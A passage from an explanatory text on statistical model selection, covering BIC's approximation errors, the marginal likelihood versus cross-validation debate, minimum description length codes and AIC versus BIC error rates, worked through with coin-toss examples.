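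The dropped terms matter most when the scores are close, when the models differ by many parameters, or when someone converts BIC into probabilities. A widely used scale treats BIC differences below 2 as weak evidence, 2 to 6 as positive, 6 to 10 as strong and above 10 as very strong. For ten extra parameters, the dropped 2π term is about 18, which could move a comparison from one end of this scale to the other. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes, 2024) repeats a warning from Kass and Raftery that BIC should not be used to calculate exact posterior probabilities even in large samples, because its proportional error in the Bayes factor does not shrink. For the fair coin, BIC gives a Bayes factor of 1.34 instead of 1.10.

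The error can have either sign. Lotfi and colleagues say that BIC tends in practice to select models that are too flexible, compared with better approximations of the marginal likelihood. In small samples its penalty can also be lighter than AICc's. For the polynomials of degrees 1, 2 and 5 fitted to 20 observations, BIC is 12.6, 9.9 and 11.7. It selects degree 2, as AICc does, but by a margin of 1.9 instead of 5.5.

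### Predicting each observation from the ones before it

The probability of a whole series is the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(data) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The negative log marginal likelihood is therefore the total log loss from predicting each observation from those before it. With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of heads after h heads in m tosses is (h + 1)/(m + 2). This is one half for the first toss and, if that lands heads, two thirds for the second. Over all 100 tosses, the loss is 100.1 bits, regardless of the order of heads and tails.

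No observation is used to predict itself, so this total contains no optimism. But many of the predictions use very little data. In leave-one-out cross-validation, every prediction uses 99 tosses, and the total was only 98.6 bits. Suppose the first ten tosses include six heads. The model of unknown bias needs 11.2 bits for those ten, compared with 10 for the fair coin, and 89.0 bits for the other 90, compared with 90. It predicts the later tosses better than the fair coin does, but has a higher total because of its first few predictions.

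The same reasoning gives BIC's penalty without an integral. A model with k parameters fitted to i observations has an expected excess loss of about k/(2i) nats when predicting the next one. Summing this from i = 1 to n gives about ½k ln n nats, or k ln n on BIC's scale. About half of the penalty comes from predictions based on the first √n observations, or the first 100 in a data set of 10,000. BIC therefore approximates the total loss from predicting each observation with the model fitted to the earlier ones. An analyst who wants to predict new data needs the error of the model fitted to all n observations, which BIC does not estimate.

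Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log marginal likelihood also equals a sum of cross-validation scores. There is one score for each p from 1 to n, found by leaving out p observations in every possible way, predicting them from the rest and averaging the log score per observation. When p = n, the model has no training data, so the score depends entirely on the prior. In the tenth of the scores with the least training data, the model trains on less than 5% of the data on average.

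They simulated 100 observations from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With priors of moderate width on the coefficients, the line had the highest marginal likelihood. When they raised the prior variance to 10,000, the constant had the highest, with a log marginal likelihood of −158.8 to the line's −160.8. Widening the prior further can make the gap as large as you like, however clear the slope is. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and it makes vague priors dangerous for choosing models even when they are harmless for estimating parameters. Mattei shows the same effect in real data on ozone levels in New York, where wind, temperature and solar radiation gradually drop out as predictors as the prior widens.

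Fong and Holmes suggest using perhaps 10% or 50% of the data as preparation and scoring only the later predictions. In their example, this selected the line under every prior they tried. But the score no longer evaluates the prior, and the analyst has to decide how much data to set aside.

### The dispute over generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood is the wrong score for choosing a predictor. It measures how probable the training data were under the prior, while the user of a trained model wants to know how well the posterior (the prior updated by the data) predicts new observations. A model with a vague prior can predict badly at first, learn quickly and end up as the better predictor, but its poor early predictions still lower its marginal likelihood.

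Their clearest example uses 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. One candidate model had all nine frequencies, and the other had only the lowest three. After about 50 points, the larger model predicted the next point better. Yet with all 100 points, the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger. The smaller model's stayed higher until there were 297 points. The researchers also scored only the predictions made after the first 85 points, which they call the conditional marginal likelihood. On this measure, the larger model scored 28.9 and the smaller 11.5.

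The prior caused much of this result. It gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, but the coefficients that generated the curve had standard deviations that fell with frequency, down to 1/81 for the ninth. With a prior that matched those standard deviations, the nine-frequency model predicted well at all sample sizes and had a higher marginal likelihood than the three-frequency model. The marginal likelihood therefore correctly indicated a bad prior, but this doesn't help an analyst choosing between the two original models, because the one with the bad prior still predicted better.

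Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) had proposed choosing neural network architectures by an approximate marginal likelihood computed from the training data alone. Lotfi and colleagues also tested this proposal, on 25 image classifiers. When the prior was narrow, the ranking by marginal likelihood agreed with the ranking by test accuracy. With wider priors the correlation became negative, although test accuracy hardly changed. Adjusting the prior's width to maximise the marginal likelihood made the overall correlation positive again, but it remained negative among the plain convolutional networks with a single prior width for the whole network. This is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself, because the scores came from Laplace's method. That method suits networks poorly, since it measures only the region around one good setting of the parameters and a network usually has many.

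The main theoretical reply comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives upper limits on out-of-sample error that hold with high probability. Germain and colleagues proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions on the loss, a higher marginal likelihood gives a tighter limit on the expected log loss of parameters drawn from the posterior. Mattei takes this as strong support for Bayesian model selection, especially in small samples. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same point and considers the debate far from settled. Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that a model with a loose limit may still predict well. The guarantee applies only to models chosen before the analyst sees the data. It weakens as the number of candidates grows and disappears if the analyst tunes the prior continuously to raise the marginal likelihood.

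Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, objects that the proposed remedy, the conditional version, still averages over part of the learning process, so with limited data it too can rank models wrongly. This happens when the model closer to the truth has a prior that fits the data badly. With enough data the scores agree, but Kirsch notes that even a large data set may not be enough.

The critics are right on the narrower point that a higher marginal likelihood does not imply better predictions. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and adds that comparisons of marginal likelihoods can be unreliable when the models are misspecified. The theorem ranks models by their guarantees, and a model with a better guarantee does not necessarily have a lower error. The criticism also applies to BIC, which approximates the marginal likelihood. An analyst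 who wants the best predictor from the present data should score the predictions each model makes after being fitted to nearly all of the data.

### What n counts

The derivation of BIC writes the total information about the parameters as n times the information in one independent observation, so n is the number of independent observations, which may differ from the number of rows in a file. If an analyst records the 100 tosses as ten rows, each with the number of heads in ten tosses, the data contain the same information about the bias. But a program that sets n = 10 will use a penalty of 2.3 instead of 4.6. The fitted coin's score then falls to 136.9 on the scale used above, and BIC now selects it.

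Grouped data raise the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose 1,000 pupils attend 20 schools, 50 in each, and the test scores of two pupils at the same school have a correlation of 0.2. For the effect of something that varies only between schools, such as funding, the effective sample size is

1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

The data contain as much information about that effect as 93 independent pupils would, so a penalty of ln 1,000 = 6.9 is too high and ln 93 = 4.5 is more appropriate. Counting schools instead gives ln 20 = 3.0, which is also defensible. Each school is then one observation with the information of about 4.6 pupils, and the difference between the two penalties moves into the Fisher information term that BIC drops. The choice of unit determines whether the implied prior carries as much information as one pupil or one school. For an effect that varies among pupils within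 each school, n should be close to 1,000, so a single n may not suit every parameter in the model.

Time series behave similarly. In a first-order autoregression with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, 500 values carry about as much information about the mean as 56 independent values would, but the information about the autoregressive coefficient grows with the full length of the series. In survival studies, the information about a death rate depends on the number of deaths, so a study with 10,000 patients and 50 deaths has an effective n nearer to 50.

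Correcting n does not repair a likelihood that ignores dependence. In the example of the clerk who entered 50 tosses twice, 30 of the 50 were heads. With the tosses entered once, BIC is 69.3 for the fair coin and 71.2 for the fitted one. Doubling the file cuts the fair coin's lead from 1.9 to 0.6. If the analyst corrects n to 50 but leaves the doubled likelihood alone, the fitted coin wins, 138.5 to 138.6. The model has to describe the dependence before it is worth asking which n belongs in the penalty.

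### When to calculate the marginal likelihood itself

Lanterman advises using the approximations only when the integral is too complex to calculate directly. The integral has an exact formula for the coin and for linear regression with suitable priors. Calculating it directly also removes the need to choose n, because the likelihood and the prior already determine how much information the data contain.

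Specifying a prior is most worthwhile when the analyst knows something about the parameters. Someone with good reason to think that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can use a uniform prior over that range. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayes factor is then 2.3 in favour of the unknown bias, whereas a uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives 1.10 in favour of the fair coin. A careful analyst would report both and conclude that the tosses are weak evidence about whether the coin is fair.

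The prior must not come from the data used to score the model. An analyst who sees 60 heads and then concentrates the prior at 0.6 gets a score of 134.6, which is the training error with no penalty. Lotfi and colleagues showed a subtler form of this problem by training a neural network that was part of the prior to maximise the marginal likelihood. The model overfitted and made overconfident predictions away from the training data. Vague priors are safer for parameters that appear in every candidate model, such as the intercept of a regression, because the arbitrary constant cancels in the Bayes factor.

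The integral may be too hard to compute for large models. Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior is simple, but in a model with many parameters almost none of the draws will fit the data, so the estimate is too noisy to use. More elaborate sampling methods work for moderately sized models. BIC remains useful when n is much larger than k, the likelihood has a single well-defined peak, and the leading candidate is ahead by much more than the dropped terms could plausibly total. Mixtures and neural networks lack such a peak, and for them even the k ln n term can be wrong.

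## MDL: choosing the model that compresses the data most

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data, where a description is a string of 0s and 1s from which the data can be reconstructed exactly. Regularities in the data make short descriptions possible. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of a series of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001 throughout. A one-line program can print this series. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole series.

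The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can calculate it for every data set, and in small samples it can depend heavily on the programming language. Rissanen therefore used only codes based on statistical models. For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100, encoding the tosses takes 100 bits with the fair-coin model. It takes 100.8 bits with the model of unknown bias and the code Rissanen came to prefer, so MDL chooses the fair-coin model, as BIC does.

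### Why a code is a probability distribution

Imagine a sender who will observe some data and transmit them to a receiver. Before the sender sees the data, the two agree on a code, which assigns a string of bits (a codeword) to every possible data set. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one ends. If the letters a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the string 0010011 can only mean aabac.

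Short codewords are scarce. Suppose somebody produces a random stream of bits by tossing a fair coin. The probability that the stream starts with a particular codeword of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. It cannot start with two different codewords, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities for all the codewords therefore add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

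Here L(x) is the length of the codeword for data set x, and the sum runs over all possible data sets. For the three letters, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the codeword lengths of some prefix code.

Every code therefore corresponds to a probability distribution, Q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), and every distribution Q corresponds to a code with lengths −log₂ Q(x), rounded up. (If a code's probabilities add up to less than 1, the rest belongs to unused codewords.) Rounding adds less than one bit per message, and a whole data set can be one message, so MDL ignores the rounding. Analysts don't have to write out the codewords, because they only compare lengths.

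A code length is thus a log loss in bits. The fair-coin model corresponds to sending the tosses as they are, and the model fitted at 0.6 corresponds to a code that uses fewer bits for heads than for tails. A statistician can use that code without believing that such a coin produced the data. Rissanen thought statisticians should not assume a true distribution, and a code length can be calculated without one.

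Because short codewords are scarce, a code is also unlikely to save many bits by luck. If the coin is fair, the probability that a given code saves K bits or more is at most 2⁻ᴷ, however many tosses there are. For 10 bits, that is at most 1 in 1,024. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the same limit for savings relative to any single distribution that might have produced the data. The limit holds only for a code chosen in advance, because anyone who has seen the tosses can invent a code that gives that exact series a one-bit codeword.

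### Why a model needs a single code

The model of unknown bias contains a different code for every chance of heads. The shortest of them for 60 heads in 100 tosses needs 97.1 bits, but the sender cannot simply use it, because the receiver does not know which code to decode with. Two tosses are enough to show that no single code can match the best one every time:

| Tosses | Best-fitting chance of heads | Probability under best fit | Bits under best fit | Probability divided by 2.5 | Bits |
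|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Tails, heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| Sum | | 2.5 | | 1 | |

The best-fit probabilities add up to 2.5, so by the Kraft inequality no code has those lengths. For 100 tosses the sum is 13.2. MDL instead represents the whole model by a universal code, a single code that needs nearly as few bits for any data set as the best-fitting member of the model. The difference in bits on a particular data set is called the regret.

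MDL resists overfitting because a code's probabilities must add up to at most 1. A model can be flexible enough to fit almost any data set, but its universal code cannot be short for all of them. For example, a model with a separate chance of heads for each of the 100 tosses can fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible series with zero training loss. Each series then has a best-fit probability of 1, and these add up to 2¹⁰⁰. Dividing by that sum gives every series a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a length of 100 bits, the same as the fair coin gives.

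Grünwald and Roos acknowledge that this argument shows only that MDL overfits less than maximum likelihood does. They use results on prediction and consistency to determine whether the correction is the right size.

### Rissanen's two-part code

In Rissanen's original method, the sender first transmits parameter values and then the data, using the code that those values define. The total length is

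L(θ) − log₂ P(x | θ)

where L(θ) is the number of bits that it takes to name θ. A parameter such as the chance of heads can take infinitely many values, so the sender has to round it. Finer rounding allows a closer fit but requires more bits to name the value. The following totals assume that all the permitted values have codewords of equal length:

| Permitted chances of heads | Bits to name one | Total, 60 heads | Total, 65 heads |
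|---|---|---|---|
| 101 values: 0, 0.01, …, 1 | 6.7 | 103.8 | 100.1 |
| 9 values: 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 3.2 | 100.3 | 97.3 |
| 3 values: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.6 | 101.6 | 98.6 |

The finest grid wastes so many bits that it does not beat the fair coin even with 65 heads. The grid of nine does best in both columns, although its result for 60 heads is slightly better than usual because 0.6 is one of its values. With 65 heads, rounding adds 0.8 bits.

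The best spacing follows from the approximation used to derive AIC, in which an error of e in a parameter adds about ½nVe² nats to the log loss. With a spacing of d, the squared rounding error averages d²/12. Naming the value costs ln(1/d) nats plus a constant. The sum of the two costs,

ln(1/d) + nVd²/24

is smallest when d = √(12/(nV)), which is about 3.5 standard errors of the estimate. For a nearly fair coin, that is 0.17 with 100 tosses and 0.017 with 10,000. Any greater precision describes noise. The number of permitted values grows in proportion to √n, so each parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant.

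This is half of BIC's penalty of k ln n, converted to bits. Rissanen and Schwarz published their versions in the same year, and some authors still use "MDL" to mean BIC. Grünwald objects because the two-part code was only the first of several codes and the constant can be important.

Almost any two-part code eventually leads to the true model if the code for the parameters stays the same as n grows. That is little help with 100 observations, as the table shows. Rissanen's early papers included a principle for designing the parameter code, but many practitioners used whatever code seemed reasonable. The search for a less arbitrary choice led to codes that do not transmit parameters.

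### The normalised maximum likelihood code

The last two columns of the two-toss table show the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code. It takes the probability of each data set under the best-fitting member of the model and divides by the sum of these probabilities over all data sets:

P_NML(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ_y P(y | θ̂(y))

The logarithm of the sum in the denominator is the model's complexity. For two tosses it is log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits, and the code for every series is exactly that much longer than its best-fit probability alone would require. For 100 tosses the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, one for each series, but all series with the same number of heads have the same best-fit probability. Grouping them leaves 101 terms, which add up to 13.2, so the complexity is 3.7 bits.

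With 60 heads, the NML length is 97.1 + 3.7 = 100.8 bits, compared with 100 for the fair coin, so MDL selects the fair coin. With 65 heads, the NML length is 93.4 + 3.7 = 97.1 bits, and MDL selects the unknown bias. It does so whenever there are at least 62 heads or at most 38. A fair coin reaches that threshold in about 2% of series, BIC's threshold in 3.5% and AIC's in 13%.

Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that NML has the smallest possible worst-case regret. NML has the same regret on every data set, and its probabilities add up to 1. Any other code's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so it must give at least one data set a lower probability than NML does. On that data set, its code length is longer and its regret is higher. This minimax property requires no assumption about where the data came from, and it treats all members of the model equally. Rissanen made NML the basis of MDL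 in 1996.

The sum in the denominator can also be interpreted as the number of distributions in the model that the data can tell apart. For a model that contains M distributions, the sum approaches M as n grows, and it is smaller when some of them are hard to distinguish. On this reading, 100 tosses can distinguish about 13 different coins.

The sum in NML is often impossible to calculate. It also depends on n, so the sender must know the sample size before starting. Someone who collects data until the money runs out doesn't know n in advance. Grünwald and Roos show that the code for two tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.4, while the code for three tosses gives the same start a probability of 0.397.

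### The Bayesian mixture

Averaging the likelihood over a prior gives the marginal likelihood, which also defines a universal code, called a mixture code. With a uniform prior, this code uses 100.1 bits to encode a sequence of 100 tosses with 60 heads.

Mixtures give shorter codes than two-part codes with the same weights. A two-part code reserves several codewords for each data set, one for every parameter value the sender might name first, but uses only the shortest. A mixture adds together the probabilities corresponding to all these codewords. For 60 heads and the grid of nine coins, this reduces the length from 100.27 to 99.96 bits, almost the same as with the fair coin.

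The choice of prior affects how the regret varies across data sets. A uniform prior gives a shorter code than NML for 60 heads, but if all 100 tosses land heads, its regret is 6.7 bits, compared with 3.7 for NML. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. For the coin, it gives more weight than the uniform prior to chances near 0 and 1, and its regret for 60 heads is 3.65 bits, close to NML's 3.72. In well-behaved models, the Jeffreys and NML codes become practically indistinguishable as n grows, as long as the estimates stay away from the edges of the parameter range. A Bayesian may choose any prior that expresses a belief, whereas someone using MDL prefers one that keeps the worst-case regret low.

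### The prequential code

In a prequential code, the sender and the receiver both predict each observation with a model fitted to the earlier ones. Both fit the same data, so the sender doesn't need to transmit any parameters. The total code length is the sum of the log losses of the predictions. Rissanen and Philip Dawid introduced this approach independently in 1984. It resembles cross-validation, except that it predicts each observation exactly once, using only earlier data.

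Plain maximum likelihood is unsuitable for the early predictions because it can give possible outcomes a probability of zero. If the first two tosses are heads, it gives tails a probability of zero, and a tail on the third toss makes the code infinitely long. The usual remedy is to add a small number of imaginary observations. Adding one head and one tail before the first toss gives the same predictions as the mixture with a uniform prior, and adding half of each gives the same predictions as the mixture with Jeffreys's prior. For most other models the predictions match only approximately, and the total code length can depend on the order of the observations.

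In *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, Hansen and Yu applied these codes to Dow Jones share index data from 1962 to 1988. For each of 6,429 trading days, they recorded whether the day's return was higher than the previous day's and whether a measure of volatility had risen. Writing out either series takes 6,429 bits.

| Code | Returns | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 6,429 | 6,429 |
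| Unknown bias, two-part | 6,441 | 5,789 |
| Unknown bias, mixture or prequential | 6,434 | 5,782 |

Volatility rose on only 31% of days, so modelling the bias shortened the code for that series by 10%. The return was higher than the day before on 49.5% of days, too close to half for modelling the unknown bias to shorten the code. But rejecting one model with MDL doesn't show that a series is random, and the returns were far from random. When Hansen and Yu used a prequential code in which the probability of a rise depended on whether there had been one the day before, the length fell to 6,181 bits, because rises and falls tended to alternate.

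Prequential codes are attractive for complicated models, including neural networks, because they require only a fitting procedure that outputs probabilities. Their guarantee is weaker than those of the other codes, though. The expected regret is about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter if the data come from the model. If they do not, Grünwald and Roos report that, for a one-parameter model, this figure has to be multiplied by

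(variance of the data) / (variance under the closest member of the model)

If an analyst fits a Poisson model, whose variance equals its mean, to 1,000 counts whose variance is twice their mean, the regret is about 10 bits instead of 5. No other estimator removes the problem in general, as long as every prediction is a member of the model. Slightly widening the predictions does remove it, for instance by widening a normal prediction by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate.

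### Fit plus (k/2) log n plus a constant

For well-behaved models with a fixed number of parameters k, all four codes have approximately the same length in large samples:

code length ≈ −log₂ P(x | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n + C

For the prequential code, this holds on average if the data come from the model. For the other codes, it holds for individual data sets whose estimates stay away from the edges of the parameter range, though the two-part code must also state its parameters to a well-chosen precision. Rissanen proved in 1986 that the (k/2) log₂ n term is essentially unavoidable. Whatever code is used, a sender who doesn't know the true parameters needs on average about this many more bits than one who does, except at a negligible set of parameter values.

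The constant C does not grow with n, but it differs between codes and between models. For NML it is

C = −(k/2) log₂ 2π + log₂ ∫ √det V(θ) dθ

where V(θ) is the Fisher information in one observation and the integral covers the whole parameter range. For the coin, V(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π. The approximate complexity for 100 tosses is therefore 3.32 − 1.33 + 1.65 = 3.65 bits, compared with the exact 3.72.

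The version of this formula that Grünwald and Roos print is missing the logarithm in front of the integral, which would make the coin's complexity 5.1 bits. *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (Grunwald, 2000) and the 2004 tutorial both include the logarithm. However, the tutorial's coin example mistakenly inverts the Fisher information, which would make the complexity only 0.65 bits.

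For the coin, the different codes give similar results:

| Code for the unknown bias | 60 heads | 65 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit in hindsight (not a valid code) | 97.1 | 93.4 |
| Two-part, nine values | 100.3 | 97.3 |
| NML | 100.8 | 97.1 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 100.1 | 96.5 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys's prior | 100.7 | 97.1 |
| Best fit plus ½ log₂ n (BIC in bits) | 100.4 | 96.7 |

All the codes favour the fair coin after 60 heads and the unknown bias after 65. But the margins at 60 heads are under one bit, so a sensible analyst would treat that result as undecided.

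The approximation is unreliable when k is not much smaller than n. The model with a separate chance of heads for each of 100 tosses has a complexity of exactly 100 bits, but (k/2) log₂ n is 332 bits. As k approaches n, each further parameter adds much less than ½ log₂ n to the complexity, so MDL and BIC can select quite different models.

### Models with the same number of parameters

AIC and BIC give the same penalty to all models with the same k and n. The NML complexity also depends on how many different data sets a model can fit, which the number of parameters only partly determines.

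Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. The restricted model still has one free parameter, and with 60 heads its best fit is also 0.6, so AIC and BIC give it the same scores as the unrestricted model. But it fits series with very many or very few heads badly, so its best-fit probabilities add up to only 2.6 instead of 13.2. This reduces its complexity from 3.7 bits to 1.4 and gives a total of 98.5 bits. MDL now selects a biased coin over a fair one, because the guarantee ruled out most of the alternatives in advance.

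Models can also differ in complexity because of their formulas. Grünwald describes two laws from psychology that relate the strength x of a stimulus, such as a light, to its perceived strength y. Each has two parameters, a and b, plus normal noise:

- Stevens's law: y = axᵇ
- Fechner's law: y = a ln(x + b)

Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt simulated many samples of four observations from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of them, although it was false. Its curve can bend upwards or downwards depending on b, whereas Fechner's can only flatten out, so Stevens's law can fit noise more closely. AIC and BIC penalise the two laws equally, so they would have chosen the wrong law in those samples. Stevens's law has a larger Fisher-information integral, so NML gives it a larger complexity. This difference stays the same as n grows, so it matters most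 in small samples.

### Infinite complexity and luckiness functions

For many common models, the sum or integral that defines the complexity is infinite. Take 100 adult heights from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ of 7 cm. If the sample mean must lie between A and B, the integral is

(B − A)√n / (σ√(2π))

The complexity is 4.5 bits for a range of 150 to 190 cm and 7.4 bits for 0 to 300 cm. Doubling the range adds one bit, so with no limits the complexity is infinite and NML does not exist.

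Restricting the range solves the problem, but any limits are arbitrary, and the code does not cover means outside them. Rissanen's solution was to transmit the limits first, using a code whose length grows very slowly as they widen. Grünwald and Roos prefer a luckiness function v(θ), a non-negative weight on the parameter values. The NML formula then uses the largest value of P(x | θ)v(θ) in place of the largest likelihood, in both the numerator and the denominator. The weights only have to make the denominator finite and do not have to add up to 1.

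For the heights, v could be a bell curve with a peak of 1 at 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The code is then 3.8 bits longer than the best fit if the sample mean is 170 cm, and 10.3 bits longer if it is 200 cm. The regret is finite for every sample mean but smaller when the data fall where the analyst hoped, which explains the name "luckiness". The manufacturer's guarantee works like a luckiness function that equals 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere. Compared with the unrestricted model, it shortens the code by 2.3 bits if there are 60 heads but lengthens it by 10.9 bits if there are 80.

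In practice, a luckiness function is much like a prior. The analyst must choose it before seeing the data to be scored, often partly subjectively, and the choice can change which model is selected. In the height example, the code is identical to a Bayesian mixture whose prior is the same bell curve. More generally, in well-behaved models, NML with luckiness function v approaches a mixture whose prior is proportional to v(θ)√det V(θ).

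The difference is mainly in what the function means and in the defaults. A Bayesian who gives a model a high prior probability thinks it is likely to be true, or at least to predict best. An MDL user can give a high weight to a model with few variables because it would be useful if it worked, even while expecting a larger model to do better eventually. When the complexity is finite, the default is v = 1, which minimises the worst-case regret. When it is infinite, Grünwald and Roos recommend setting aside the first few observations and using their likelihood as v. For the heights, one observation is enough. This default is less arbitrary than a hand-picked curve, but the result still depends on which observations come first.

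### Minimum message length

Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced the minimum message length principle (MML) in 1968, ten years before Rissanen's first paper on MDL. Like MDL, MML selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest encoding of the data, but it always uses a two-part code, so the result is a specific fitted model. Its users begin with a subjective prior over models and parameters, and design the code to minimise the expected total length under that prior. NML instead minimises the worst-case regret and needs no prior.

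The two methods often give similar answers. MML is most useful to Bayesians who need a single hypothesis. Grünwald gives the example of inferring an evolutionary tree, where an average over many different trees would be almost impossible to interpret. Choosing the parameter values with the highest posterior density is simpler, but unlike MML, it can give a different answer when the analyst expresses the same parameter on another scale, such as a variance instead of a standard deviation.

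### Choosing a code and checking its length

The best choice of code depends mostly on what the analyst can calculate:

| Kind of model | Suitable code | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible outcomes, such as coins, small tables and short Markov chains | NML with v = 1 | The sample size has to be fixed in advance |
| Normal data and linear regression | Mixture, or NML with a luckiness function | The prior or v has to come before the data |
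| Time series, and models with a fitting procedure but no convenient formula | Prequential | Early predictions need smoothing, and the order of the data may matter |
| Structures that have to be named, such as grammars and evolutionary trees | Two-part | A wasteful code for the structure can hide a good model |

The analyst then calculates the code length of the same data under each model and selects the model with the shortest. If there are few candidates, naming the chosen model takes the same number of bits whichever it is, so it does not affect the choice. With many candidates, such as all subsets of many variables, the code length has to include the bits needed to name the model. In regression, only the outcomes need encoding, because the receiver can already have the predictors. Continuous measurements have to be encoded to the same precision under every model, just as AIC values have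 to be on the same scale.

A claimed code length is valid only if a receiver could decode the message. The receiver may know everything that was fixed before the data arrived, but the sender must transmit anything chosen afterwards. If an analyst tries 16 widths for a prior and reports the shortest code length, the total must include the 4 bits needed to identify the chosen width. Similarly, an analyst who tries 8 orderings of the data in a prequential code and keeps the best must add 3 bits.

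For discrete data, the Kraft inequality provides a direct test of whether L(x) is a valid code length, because the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over every possible data set must not exceed 1. A small n is often enough to expose a failure. The hindsight lengths fail with two tosses, where their sum is 2.5. AIC's corrected log loss, read as a code length, passes with two tosses but fails with three. With 100 tosses its sum is 4.9 and BIC's is 1.3. Both criteria penalize the unknown bias slightly too little to count as code lengths, though AIC was never meant to be one. Hansen and Yu point out that a mixture also fails if its prior does not integrate to a finite value, because its total probability is infinite.

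When there are too many possible data sets to sum over, simulation can reveal some errors. The analyst repeatedly generates data from a simple fixed distribution, such as a fair coin, and compares the claimed code lengths with those under that distribution. Savings of 5 bits or more should occur in at most 1 in 32 simulations. If they are clearly more common, the claimed lengths do not come from a valid code. Passing is weaker evidence, because the simulations may miss rare data sets whose claimed lengths are much too short.

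## Choosing between AIC and BIC

AIC adds 2 for each parameter and BIC adds ln n, so BIC has the heavier penalty whenever there are at least eight observations. For a single extra parameter, each criterion works like a significance test. Fitting a useless parameter still lowers minus twice the log-likelihood, and in large samples the drop follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC keeps the parameter if the drop exceeds 2, which has a probability of about 16% at any large n. BIC keeps it if the drop exceeds ln n, which has a probability of about 3% with 100 observations and 0.2% with 10,000.

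AIC favors adding a parameter when its estimate is more than 1.41 standard errors from the value the simpler model assumes, regardless of sample size. BIC's threshold is 2.15 standard errors with 100 observations and 3.03 with 10,000. The criteria disagree about estimates between the two thresholds. For example, 60 heads in 100 tosses is two standard errors above the 50 expected from a fair coin, so AIC favors estimating the coin's probability of heads, while BIC favors fixing it at one half.

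### How often each criterion picks the wrong coin

In 100 tosses, AIC selects the unknown bias from 58 heads upwards and BIC from 61 (or the same numbers of tails). The binomial distribution then gives the error rates:

| Real chance of heads | Mistake | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Selects the unknown bias | 13% | 3.5% |
| 0.6 | Selects the fair coin | 30% | 54% |

AIC rejects the fair coin 13% of the time in this example, instead of 16%, because the number of heads must be a whole number. A stricter threshold would reject a fair coin less often but miss a biased coin more often. More data almost eliminate the risk of missing a biased coin under both criteria. With 1,000 tosses, either would nearly always detect a 0.6 chance of heads, but AIC would still reject a fair coin about 16% of the time.

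Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, found the same pattern in simulated data from a cubic curve with noise, using both criteria to choose among polynomials of degree 1 to 5. With 10 observations, each criterion selected the right degree in about half of 1,000 data sets. With 50 observations, AIC was right in 76% and BIC in 93%, and with 1,000 observations, AIC was right in 78% and BIC in 99%. AIC had almost stopped improving because its success rate in large samples levels off at about 79% when there are two useless terms to reject, as there are here.

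### What the mistakes cost

A wrong choice may matter little for prediction. The next table gives the average extra log loss, in bits over 100 new tosses, compared with knowing the real chance of heads. It includes two analysts who ignore the criteria. One always calls the coin fair, and the other always uses the observed proportion.

| Real chance of heads | Always fair | Always fitted | AIC | BIC |
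|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.60 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.65 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

With a fair coin, AIC makes almost four times as many mistakes as BIC, but BIC's advantage is only 0.2 bits. BIC's mistakes lose 4.6 bits each on average, compared with 2.9 for AIC's, because only a very misleading sample passes BIC's threshold. If the real chance of heads is 0.6, BIC's stricter threshold loses 0.6 bits more than AIC's.

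When the true probability is 0.55, the two models predict equally well on average. Choosing between them with AIC or BIC gives worse predictions than always using either one, because both criteria keep the estimate when it is far from one half, which tends to be when it is too high.

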